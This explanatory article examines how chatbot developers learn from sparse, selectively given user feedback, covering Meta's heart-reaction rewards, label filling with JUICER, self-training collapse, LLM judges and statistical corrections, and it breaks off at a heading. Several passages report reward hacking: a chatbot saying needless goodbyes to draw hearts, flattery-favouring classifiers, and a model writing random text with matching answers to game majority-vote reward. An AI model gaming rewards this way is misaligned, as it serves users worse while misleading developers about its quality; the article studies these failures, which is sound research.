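The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. In another example from Han and colleagues' paper, a user greets the assistant and the high-scoring reply begins, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." This is reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version still used "bye"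 nearly three times as often as the baseline. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The habit came from the training data, in which users often pressed the heart as they finished a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

A goodbye may raise the chance of a reaction more than it raises satisfaction, though Han and colleagues do not test this. The product formula allows a rough check. If the average message satisfied 80% of users, a goodbye that satisfied everyone would get only 1.25 times as many hearts, assuming satisfied users were equally likely to react to both. To get twice as many, users satisfied by the goodbye would have to be at least 1.6 times as likely to react as users satisfied by the average message. Satisfaction alone could explain the doubling only if the average message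 satisfied at most half of its users.

Research on messages between people lends some support to this reading. In *The Use of iMessage Tapbacks as Sequence-Closing Seconds*, Rudin (2025) examined group chats among friends and found that a heart or a thumbs-up lets someone acknowledge a message without prolonging the exchange. The hearts typically answered offers and promises. Meta AI's goodbyes often contained offers too, such as "I'll be here if you need anything". However, Rudin's published analysis covers only three extracts, and people may use hearts differently with a chatbot.

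A heart on a goodbye may also express satisfaction with the whole conversation. People who got what they came for are more likely to say thanks and leave, which prompts the chatbot to say goodbye, and they then put the heart on that last message. In that case the goodbye shows that the user was already satisfied, and adding one to an unfinished conversation does nothing for the user. To separate these explanations, Meta would have to ask a random sample of users how satisfied they were, with and without an added goodbye.

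Goodbyes explain little of the overall increase in hearts. If they continued to attract twice as many hearts as the average message, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would have raised the heart rate by only about 2%, compared with a total increase of 28%. The rest must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone, and it is much harder to tell whether those changes served users better or were just more effective at prompting reactions. Removing every unnecessary "bye" would fix the most visible problem but leave most of that question open.

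Han and colleagues suggest rewarding P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two. That would probably stop the model from answering a greeting with a farewell. It would not help in choosing between two helpful responses, because the one that draws more reactions would still get the higher reward.

### How Meta later used these signals

Meta has since reported more problems of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the development of AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained classifiers to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They also counted messages without a reaction as 0. They concluded that the classifiers were too easy to exploit to use directly as targets for reinforcement learning.

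Users often gave no thumbs-up to a character's clarifying question, only to the concrete answer that followed. The classifier therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the excessive eagerness to please that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in an update to ChatGPT.

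The other two problems come from the context of the reply. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a classifier could predict reactions by recognising the use, regardless of the reply's quality. Classifiers also relied too heavily on how happy the user had sounded earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation, and used them to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning. Annotators' preferences provided the main reward. Ranking exploits a flawed score less than reinforcement learning does, because the developer chooses among responses that existing models have written, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the model to find higher-scoring responses. The two predictions may also partly correct each other, since a needless goodbye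 might earn a thumbs-up but makes the user less likely to continue.

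## What goes wrong when a model fills in the missing labels?

Meta's reaction classifiers counted every message without a heart or a thumb as a 0. A developer can instead have a model estimate what the silent users thought, and train on those estimates as if users had supplied them. Shi and colleagues, another group at Meta, developed JUICER to do this in 2022. They used it to improve BlenderBot 2, which is long obsolete, but newer methods fill in labels in much the same way. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), an unrated response counts as good if a reward model scores it above a threshold, and as bad otherwise.

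### JUICER's four steps

JUICER needs some rated replies, some corrections of bad replies, and the complaints users type into the conversation. In an example from the paper, the chatbot brings up Harry Styles while a user is chatting about watermelons, and the user objects to the sudden change of topic.

1. The developer trains a satisfaction classifier on the rated replies. The developer also trains a second model, the reply corrector, to turn a bad reply and the user's complaint into a better reply.
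2. The classifier labels every unrated reply as good or bad.
3. For each bad reply, the corrector writes 60 alternatives, such as replies that stay on the subject of fruit. The classifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the correction.
4. The developer retrains the chatbot on the good replies and the corrections.

An optional addition called DIRECTOR teaches the chatbot to avoid wording typical of bad replies. Before the last step, a filter removes about 38% of the corrections, because complaints such as "You are talking nonsense!" don't show what a better reply would be.

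To test JUICER, Shi and colleagues kept the ratings on a fifth of their training data and hid the rest. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good replies and its accuracy on bad ones, was about 95% when it could read the user's next message and about 75% when it could not. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows the share of replies that crowdworkers marked as good while chatting with each version of the chatbot.

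| Further training of BlenderBot 2 | Good replies |
|---|---|
| None | 33.2% |
| Human corrections from the labelled fifth | 39.4% |
| JUICER | 41.9% |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% |
| Best method with all the labels | 47.0% |

With a fifth of the labels, JUICER and DIRECTOR together achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement possible with all of them. But the human corrections alone produced half of that gain, and the filled-in "good" labels seem to have added very little. When the researchers used those labels without the automatic corrections, the chatbot's wording matched human-written replies about as closely as it did after training on the human corrections (15.8 against 15.6 on one test, and 17.9 for both on another). Adding the automatic corrections, which draw on what users wrote, raised the scores to 16.2 and 18.5. The filled-in "bad" labels may have helped more, since DIRECTOR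 uses them, but the published comparisons don't isolate their effect.

### Why this was an easy test

Shi and colleagues hid ratings at random, so κ was 1 and whatever the classifier learned from the rated replies applied equally well to the unrated ones. Their results show that filling in labels can work when labels are missing completely at random, but their experiment didn't include selection bias.

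The written complaints made the task even easier. Crowdworkers explained what was wrong after every bad reply, and the researchers left these explanations in the conversations even where they hid the rating. The next message alone was often enough to classify the reply as good or bad. Real users may just change the subject or leave, and Shi and colleagues warn that the classifier might do worse without such complaints.

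Without further training, the classifier did much worse on 923 replies from the public deployment of BlenderBot 3. Balanced accuracy was 59.7% with the next message and 56.6% without it. Including the next message had added 21 percentage points on the original dataset, but it added only 3 in deployment. The missing complaints can't explain the whole fall, because the version without the next message also lost 18 points. Some of the loss probably came from the change of chatbot and users. Crowdworkers rather than users judged the deployed replies, so some apparent errors may be cases where the user would have agreed with the classifier.

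### How selective ratings shift the classifier

Suppose that users now choose whether to rate, and that everyone who does is honest. Let p be the true probability that a certain kind of response satisfies its user. A classifier trained only on rated responses learns the odds of satisfaction among raters, which are p·r+ to (1 − p)·r−. As with the naive average, these are the true odds divided by κ. Taking logarithms gives

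learned log-odds = true log-odds − log κ

The same algebra applies to medical studies that recruit patients and healthy people at different rates. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows that this changes only the constant term of a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It also notes that researchers can't recover the true constant from the selected data unless they know the two rates.

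In the running example κ is 6, so the shift is −log 6, or about −1.8, and a response that satisfies 80% of users scores 40%. If all 10,000 responses are like this, filling in the missing labels gives the developer the same wrong average as before, but it now seems to come from 10,000 labels instead of 200. *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) makes the general point that filled-in labels inherit the bias of the observed ones whenever the chance that a label is missing depends on the label itself.

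The shift matters less when the evidence is clear. A response that is 98% likely to have satisfied its user still scores 89%, and one that is certain to have done so scores 100%. If the user's next message nearly always made clear what they thought, as it did in JUICER's dataset, even very selective ratings would distort the scores little. They distort the scores most in uncertain cases, where a developer most needs a prediction. A developer who calls a response good only when it scores above 50% will label as bad every response with a true probability below 6/7, or about 86%.

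A constant κ preserves the ranking of responses, but a κ that varies by topic can reverse it. Suppose that 60% of answers about code satisfy users, and that these users are equally likely to leave a rating whether or not they are satisfied. Suppose also that 90% of answers about letters satisfy users, but that these users are nine times as likely to leave a rating when they are dissatisfied. If ratings match satisfaction, 60% of the ratings for code will be positive, but only 50% of those for letters.

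| | Code | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of satisfaction | 60% | 90% |
| True odds | 1.5 | 9 |
| κ | 1 | 9 |
| Learned odds | 1.5 | 1 |
| Learned probability | 60% | 50% |

The classifier now ranks the answers about code above the letters. This reversal occurs whenever κ is more than six times as large for letters as for code, because the true odds differ by a factor of six. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021) derives the remedy of shifting each group's log-odds by its own amount or, equivalently, giving each group its own threshold. With a single threshold like the one in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, the classifier would label most of the good letters bad if the threshold were strict enough for code. But to set separate thresholds, a developer must know κ for each topic and can't learn it from the ratings.

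Even a constant κ preserves the order only if the classifier can represent the true pattern. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) gives an example in which the effect of eating oatmeal depends on family history, but the statistical model assumes it is the same for everyone. Oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of the outcome by about 4 in a full sample, but by 0.44 in a sample selected by outcome. Selection changed which people most influenced the estimate, and the model could not fit both groups. A small satisfaction classifier trained on a few hundred ratings could easily be too simple in the same way.

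### When most of the "bad" labels are wrong

An inaccurate classifier can also do harm without any selection bias. Suppose a classifier is right about 60% of satisfactory responses and 60% of unsatisfactory ones. JUICER's classifier averaged 59.7% on BlenderBot 3, though its accuracy may have differed between the two groups. In the running example, the hypothetical classifier would label 3,200 of the 8,000 satisfactory responses and 1,200 of the 2,000 unsatisfactory ones as bad, so 73% of its 4,400 "bad" labels would be wrong.

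| Accuracy on both kinds | Called bad | Share of these that are wrong | Called good | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,300 | 17% | 7,700 | 1% |
| 75% | 3,500 | 57% | 6,500 | 8% |
| 60% | 4,400 | 73% | 5,600 | 14% |

The "good" labels look much better mainly because most responses were good to begin with. A developer who labelled all 10,000 responses good would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 14% for the classifier.

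This problem was hard to see in JUICER's own dataset because only about half of the replies were good, so at 60% accuracy, 40% of the "bad" labels would have been wrong. The problem grows as chatbots improve. If 95% of replies were good, the same classifier would label 4,100 of every 10,000 replies "bad", and 93% of those labels would be wrong.

When JUICER wrongly labels a reply "bad", the corrector rewrites a reply that the user liked, and DIRECTOR steers the chatbot away from the original wording. The classifier is also not much use for checking the rewrites. Shi and colleagues report that for 99.96% of bad replies, it approved at least one of the 60 alternatives. No user had reacted to these alternatives, so the classifier was probably about 75% accurate at best. If it wrongly approves a quarter of bad replies, and its errors are independent, it is almost certain to approve at least one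 of 60 even if all of them are bad. The alternatives probably resembled one another, so the errors would not have been fully independent, but a 99.96% approval rate is still weak evidence that the corrections were good. Picking the highest-scoring alternative also favours those that the classifier scores too highly.

### What repeated training does to the errors

In self-training, a developer trains a model on filled-in labels, uses the improved model to label the data again, and repeats the process. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) notes that this procedure has a long record of success with large collections of unlabelled data but has also failed badly in some cases.

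In the running example, suppose the classifier can't tell the responses apart and, because of selective ratings, scores them all at 40%. With a threshold of 50%, the developer labels all 9,800 unrated responses bad. The next classifier trains on 80 good examples and 9,920 bad ones and estimates a 0.8% chance of satisfaction, when the true figure is 80%. If 90% of responses had been satisfactory, the first classifier would have scored them all at 60%, the developer would have labelled every unrated response good, and the second classifier would have scored them above 99%. Using the original 40% as the label, instead of rounding it down to 0, would prevent this exaggeration but would not correct the first classifier's error.

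Real classifiers distinguish between responses, so they should drift less, but experiments with mathematical problems have produced similar failures. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the training algorithm rewarded those that reached the most common answer. On two collections of problems, this worked about as well as training with the true answers and roughly doubled the model's accuracy on other tests. On a third, harder collection, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, so its solutions agreed. Longer training on one of the first two collections led to a similar collapse.

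The collapse can begin with a few wrong labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that once a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes that answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The majority answer was wrong more often on harder questions.

Taking more votes doesn't necessarily make a label more accurate. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the error caused by sampling too few solutions from the error that remains however many the model writes. If there are two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority of 31 attempts is right about 87% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the same majorities are wrong about 87% and 98% of the time.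 A larger vote makes the label more consistent in both cases, and a developer can't tell which case applies without outside information. Collecting more voluntary ratings has the same limitation.

True labels for even some cases can help. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong filled-in labels as the main cause of collapse, and reports that replacing a well-chosen subset of them with true labels prevented it, while other ways of choosing the subset did not. For conversations, people would have to supply such labels, for instance through a random audit.

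It's uncertain how far these results carry over to user satisfaction. In mathematics, agreement between separate attempts is evidence that an answer is right, which probably explains the early gains, but a satisfaction classifier has no such evidence. However, developers who fill in labels usually keep real ratings in the training data, which limits how far the model can drift. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for training personalised reward models, combines human labels with filled-in ones in each round and starts again from a randomly initialised model. It also adjusts the scale of the scores using only human-labelled examples. These precautions should limit the build-up of errors, but if the human labels were voluntary ratings with a κ of 6, the adjusted scores would match the ratings and still be too low.

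Reward models also have biases that don't come from missing labels. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. If a developer fills in labels with a reward model that overrates confident answers, the next model will train on data that overstates how much confidence pleases users.

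### When the judge has not seen the complaint

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can prompt an LLM judge to label each unrated response as satisfactory or not. The judge isn't trained on the product's ratings, so κ doesn't affect its labels. But it may miss problems that only the user noticed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* measures how often this happens by comparing revisions made with and without a user's complaint.

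The researchers used 2,000 artificial complaints and 1,000 real ones. For the artificial ones, they took 500 difficult questions about programming, mathematics and logic, each with an answer from OpenAI's o3. A language model made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a condition. It also wrote a complaint that a user might make about each faulty version. For the real complaints, the researchers used language models to search public chat logs and discard objections that reflected only one person's needs, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should have been vegan.

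Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each answer once with the complaint and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision dealt with the complaint. In a separate comparison, it was given the conversation and both revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the better revision or declared a tie.

| | Artificial, Gemini 3 Flash | Artificial, Qwen3-8B | Real, Gemini 3 Flash | Real, Qwen3-8B |
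|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the complaint | 86% | 49% | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with the complaint | 96% | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the informed revision, all cases | 27% | 51% | 33% | 35% |
| Judge chose the informed revision, only that one fixed the problem | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

Complaints helped both Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, which gained more. In a further test on some of the artificial cases, just telling the model that its answer was wrong raised the share of problems it fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B. A thumbs-down may therefore help a model even though it doesn't identify the mistake.

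Preferring the uninformed revision isn't always an error, because both revisions may have fixed the problem. The last row of the table therefore covers only cases in which the informed revision fixed the problem and the uninformed one did not, so a perfect judge would score 100%. On real complaints, the judge chose the corrected answer 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

The judge could usually spot an error when nothing else differed, preferring o3's original answers to copies with an inserted error at least 96% of the time. It had more trouble when the two texts also differed in other ways. Models that saw the complaint made more changes to content, while those that didn't made more changes to tone and formatting, and the judge appears to have favored the better presentation. The researchers suggest that this bias also explains an earlier result in *User Feedback in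 Human-LLM Dialogues*, where rewrites that ignored users' complaints scored higher.

A model also tends to be less accurate when it judges errors it can't fix unaided. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the corrected one 88% of the time if it could fix the same error unaided, but 72% of the time if it needed the complaint. If a developer uses a model to judge a chatbot of similar ability, the filled-in labels will therefore probably be least accurate for the mistakes the chatbot can't find on its own.

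The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for artificial ones. Human annotators assessed a sample of cases to check Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.81 for artificial complaints but only 0.24 for 63 real ones. The last row of the table depends on these verdicts, so many of its real cases may not be ones in which only the informed revision fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash, restricting the real cases in this way hardly changed the judge's choices (34%, compared with 33% overall). Either those choices barely depended on whether the problem had been fixed, or the verdicts were too inaccurate to identify the right cases. Nobody checked the judge's choices by hand, because the responses were too long and technical. The more reliable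 artificial cases suggest a failure rate that is lower but still substantial.

### Judges agree better with onlookers than with users

A more direct test compares a judge's scores with the ratings users gave in their own conversations. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 6,474 responses from conversations in Chinese. The 90 users, many of them students, were planning meals, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill, and they rated each response from 1 to 5. Judges given no information about the individual user produced scores that correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. Simply reusing a score that the same person had given in a similar earlier situation achieved a correlation of 0.33.

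Much of what the judges missed was therefore specific to individual users, such as how generously they rated and how much detail they wanted. When the researchers gave the judge a summary of the user's past ratings, the correlation rose to 0.36. These tests used the small Qwen3-8B, and a stronger model might do better. With similar summaries, GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. But a developer with sparse feedback can seldom provide such a summary, because most users have rated little or nothing.

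Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, studied 21 computer science researchers who tried an assistant that tailors literature reports to its user. In 90-minute interviews, the participants approved of 73% of its outputs. The researchers then tested whether four LLM judges could predict which outputs each participant had liked, given the same context the participant had seen and six examples. None did significantly better than always giving the more common answer. The test was deliberately hard, since it paired each disliked output with two that the same person had liked, one of them very similar in style. Still, the complaints were about things that would be hard for a judge to determine, such as whether the assistant had overstated someone's expertise.

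Judges can look far more accurate when researchers compare them with outside annotators. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators rated how satisfactory 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated users seemed. Two LLM judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the annotators' ratings correlated with one another. Yet the agent had failed its task in 57.5% of the conversations that the annotators considered satisfactory, almost the same failure rate as in the whole sample.

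Outside readers don't always agree on how a conversation would seem to the user. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two dialogues and guessed which one the user would find more satisfying. The two annotators in a pair gave the same answer 47% of the time. LLM judges agreed with the annotators more often, 59% of the time, partly because the annotators declared many more ties.

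Annotators and LLM judges read the same transcript, so the same polite tone or confident explanation can mislead both. Neither can see, for example, whether a spreadsheet formula worked when the user tried it. High agreement between them is therefore poor evidence that a judge can supply the rating a user would have given.

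## Can statistical correction undo selective feedback?

A developer can't count on a satisfaction classifier or an LLM judge to reconstruct what silent users thought, but may not need a label for every response. A standard way to correct for people who don't answer a survey is to give extra weight to answers from groups that seldom reply. This works well when the statistician knows how likely each kind of person was to answer, but a developer collecting voluntary chatbot ratings usually doesn't know this.

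### Giving rare ratings more weight

Inverse propensity weighting counts each rated response in proportion to one over its response propensity. If e_i is the propensity of response i and N is the number of responses in the log, the estimated share of satisfactory responses is

estimated q = (1/N) · Σ F_i / e_i

where the sum covers only the rated responses. A response with a 1% chance of a rating enters the sum one time in a hundred and counts as 100 when it does, so on average it counts once. To train a satisfaction classifier or a reward model, the developer multiplies the training penalty for each rated response by the same 1/e_i.

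In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described weighting survey responses by the inverse of each person's chance of selection, which the survey's designers choose and therefore know. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to recommender systems, where people mostly rate the films they like. The paper compared two systems for predicting ratings in a simulation where each rating's chance of being visible was known. The average error on the visible ratings made the worse system look better, while the weighted average recovered both systems' true errors almost exactly.

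In the earlier example, users rated 4% of the code responses and 1% of the letters, and their satisfaction did not affect whether they left a rating. With 5,000 responses on each topic, weighting works as follows.

| Topic | Responses | Ratings | Thumbs-up | Each counts as | Weighted thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5,000 | 200 | 120 | 25 | 3,000 |
| Letters | 5,000 | 50 | 45 | 100 | 4,500 |

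The weighted thumbs-up add up to 7,500, which gives the correct figure of 75% instead of the naive 66%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because one more thumbs-up on a letter moves it by a full percentage point. Developers often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator, which goes back to a 1994 paper by James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao, combines weighting with filled-in labels. Let m(X) be a satisfaction classifier's prediction for a response and e(X) its estimated propensity. The estimate is

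estimated q = (1/N) · Σ [ m(X_i) + R_i · (F_i − m(X_i)) / e(X_i) ]

This sum covers every response, rated or not. An unrated response contributes only the classifier's prediction, because R_i = 0. A rated response also contributes the classifier's error, weighted to account for the errors on similar unrated responses.

The estimator is right on average if either the classifier or the propensities are right. In the example above, suppose the classifier wrongly predicts 70% for both topics, but the developer knows the true rating rates. The weighted errors subtract 5 points for code and add 10 for letters, giving the correct 75%. If instead the classifier is right (60% for code and 90% for letters) but the developer wrongly assumes that users rate 2.5% of everything, the classifier's errors cancel out within each topic and the estimate is again 75%.

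Both methods need e to be known, or labels to be missing at random so that the developer can estimate e from observed features. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) states the same condition for optional satisfaction surveys. Schnabel and colleagues also require every propensity to be above zero. If some type of user never rates anything, reweighting other users' ratings cannot make them represent that type.

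Selective ratings break the condition, because dissatisfaction itself makes people more likely to rate. In the running example, satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 6%. If the developer knew these rates, it could count each of the 80 thumbs-up as 100 responses and each of the 120 thumbs-down as about 17, and recover the true counts of 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied. But if all 10,000 responses look alike in the log, the developer can estimate only the overall propensity of 2%. Each thumbs-up then counts as 50 responses, and the estimated satisfaction rate is 4,000 out of 10,000, or 40%, the same as the naive average.

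The doubly robust estimate is also 40%. A classifier trained on the ratings predicts 40% for every response, and its errors on the rated ones cancel out. The estimator should work if either the classifier or the propensities are correct, but here both are wrong because whether users rate a response depends on how satisfied they are.

### Two equations, three unknowns

A cleverer estimator could not solve this problem using the ratings alone. The log shows how often responses get a thumbs-up and how often they get a thumbs-down:

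q·r+ = 0.008

(1 − q)·r− = 0.012

There are two equations and three unknowns. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the odds of a satisfactory response, q/(1 − q), equal two thirds of κ. The developer can therefore choose any κ and find a level of satisfaction that fits both equations.

| Assumed κ | r+ | r− | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 40% |
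| 3 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 67% |
| 6 | 1% | 6% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9.2% | 87% |

Every row predicts 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down. Without an assumption about κ, the ratings show only that at least 80 responses were satisfactory and at least 120 were not, so true satisfaction could be anywhere from 0.8% to 98.8%. A larger log would still provide only two equations, one for each type of rating, which are too few to determine the satisfaction rate.

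A developer also cannot safely assume that κ is above 1. In customer-service chats, *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) finds that customers who gave no rating probably had worse experiences than those who did. This conclusion relies on a model's predictions for the unrated chats, but it is a reason not to assume that most silent users are content.

Outside information can provide the missing equation. When the propensity depends on the rating itself, Schnabel and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule, which for thumbs-up gives

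r+ = P(F = 1 | R = 1) · P(R = 1) / q

The developer can get the two factors in the numerator from the log. They are 40% and 2% in the running example. To estimate q, it needs a small random sample of responses. If that sample shows 80% satisfaction, r+ is 1%. The sample already gives the developer the average it wanted, so weighting adds nothing to that measurement. But the developer can use the propensities to train on all of its voluntary ratings, and it may have far more of those than random ones.

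Schnabel and colleagues tested propensity weighting on Yahoo's music ratings. The training data contained more than 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen to rate, and the test data contained ratings of randomly chosen songs. The researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities. Weighting reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 1.89 to 0.99 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, people shopped for coats in a simulated online store, and the researchers estimated propensities only from visible features such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. Weighting reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09. The gain was much larger where the researchers had a random sample, though other differences between the datasets may explain part of this.

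*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes later methods that use a few random ratings to adjust both the propensity model and the model that fills in missing ratings. It also notes that such ratings are scarce because they are expensive.

### Cisco's attempt to do without random labels

Morandi and Viswanathan, the Cisco researchers, tried to supply the missing information from general knowledge of how people use feedback buttons. They tested the idea on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four chatbot answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. They counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7, as 62.5% of answers did.

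The method first sorts conversations into topics. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar prompts getting similar numbers, and then looks for dense groups. It found 18 topics, including debugging and creative writing. About half of the prompts fitted none of them, and Morandi and Viswanathan left these out, arguing that such sparse data would weaken the estimates. In a real deployment, though, the final figure would not cover a large share of users, whose requests might be unusual and harder to answer.

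The researchers then simulated the feedback. For each topic, they drew r+ at random between 2% and 12%, and κ between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, which made the typical κ about 3. Simulated users always rated honestly. About 17% of answers received a rating, far more than the 0.5–5% they cite for production systems.

Finally, they compared several ways of estimating overall satisfaction from these ratings. The more complex ones are Bayesian models, which combine the data with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data.

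| Method | Estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Naive average | 26% | 36 |
| Inverse propensity weighting by topic | 38% | 25 |
| Bayesian, one response rate per topic | 36% | 26 |
| Bayesian, r+ and r− shared by all topics | 85% | 22 |
| Bayesian, separate r+ and r− per topic, vague priors | 30% | 32 |
| Bayesian, separate r+ and r− per topic, informed priors | 55% | 8 |

Weighting removed only 11 of the 36 points of error because the rating probabilities it used depended only on the topic. It corrected for people rating more often in some topics than in others, but not for dissatisfied people rating more often within a topic.

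The model with shared response rates can be solved without outside knowledge. Each topic adds two equations but only one new unknown, its own share of satisfactory answers, so two topics of different quality are enough. But response rates may differ between topics. Suppose that 90% of letters and 60% of code satisfy users, r+ is 1% for both, and r− is 6% for letters and 3% for code. A model with shared rates fits the thumbs perfectly with an r+ of 1.2% and an r− of 2.4%, but it estimates that only 75% of letters and 50% of code satisfy users. Here the model underestimates satisfaction, whereas in the Cisco simulation it overestimated it by 22 points.

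The informed model did best. Its priors centred r+ on 7% (typical range 4% to 11%) and κ on 2.5 (typical range 1.4 to 4.6), and it had no informative prior on satisfaction. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates, and the model's 95% interval contained the true value every time. But the intervals were typically about 40 percentage points wide. In the main run, the interval ran from 38% to 72%, so a developer could not tell whether the assistant satisfied most of its users.

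The priors also closely resemble the simulator's settings. Seven per cent is the midpoint of the simulator's 2% to 12% range, and Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that they calibrated this value for the simulator. The prior for κ is centred slightly below the simulator's typical value. The model therefore began with nearly correct information about how simulated users behave, but a developer can't be sure of having equally good information about real users.

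The researchers tested this partly by changing the maximum κ in the simulation while keeping the priors fixed.

| Maximum κ | Error of naive average | Error of weighting by topic | Error with informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The informed model was more accurate than the others shown here whenever dissatisfied users were more likely than satisfied ones to respond. When they weren't, its error was five times that of the naive average, because its priors still assumed they were. r+ stayed between 2% and 12% throughout the test.

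A developer can't tell which model is right by checking how well each fits the ratings. The model with one response rate per topic and the informed model predicted the ratings about equally well, although the first was 26 points from the truth and the second was 8. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore warn against choosing a correction by its fit to the observed feedback.

### Setting the priors in practice

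Morandi and Viswanathan suggest a shortcut for setting the priors in real products. If half of all responses are satisfactory, r+ is twice the thumbs-up rate, and κ is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. A developer can calculate both values from dashboard figures and use them as the centres of the priors.

In the running example, the shortcut gives an r+ of 1.6% and a κ of 1.5. Putting these values back into the two equations gives q = 50%, which is the shortcut's starting assumption. The priors are wide enough to allow other answers, but the true κ of 6 is more than two standard deviations from its prior's centre, so the model would give it a low probability.

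Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the priors can compensate for the error as long as true satisfaction is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. The running example, at 80%, falls outside that range, as does the real deployment they cite, which had 34% positive ratings and an estimated quality of 83%. That estimate comes from Gupta and Morandi's disclosure, whose core method is the model with one response rate per topic. In the simulation, that model was off by 26 points.

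The researchers recommend varying the priors within plausible limits and checking whether the answer changes much. They conclude that if it does, the data contain too little information for any correction. In the running example, changing κ from 3 to 10 raises estimated satisfaction from 67% to 87%, so the developer should report a range unless it has better evidence about κ.

### Learning from positive feedback alone

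Copies, shares and hearts give the developer even less information, because they identify only some of the satisfied users. The remaining users include both those who disliked the response and those who liked it but did nothing. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on this kind of data, using known positives and a mixed group, with no known negatives.

One common version uses the known positives to work out how much of the pool is really positive. Suppose the classifier gives each response a score s between 0 and 1. Ideally, training would penalise low scores on satisfactory responses and high scores on unsatisfactory ones, but the developer has no confirmed unsatisfactory responses. It can instead minimise

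q · E₊[−log s] + E[−log(1 − s)] − q · E₊[−log(1 − s)]

where E₊ is an average over the known positives and E is an average over all responses. The middle term penalises high scores on everything, including responses that users liked. The last term removes the part due to those satisfactory responses. What remains is the penalty for high scores on unsatisfactory responses, although the developer has not identified any of them individually.

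This calculation requires the developer to know q, and the known positives must be a fair sample of all satisfactory responses. Neither condition is likely to hold for a deployed chatbot. If the running example had only a thumbs-up button, the developer would learn from the log only that q·r+ = 0.008. Satisfaction could be 80% with an r+ of 1%, or 40% with an r+ of 2%. The sample would also be unfair if people copied useful code but rarely copied a comforting reply.

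### ImplicitRM's four groups

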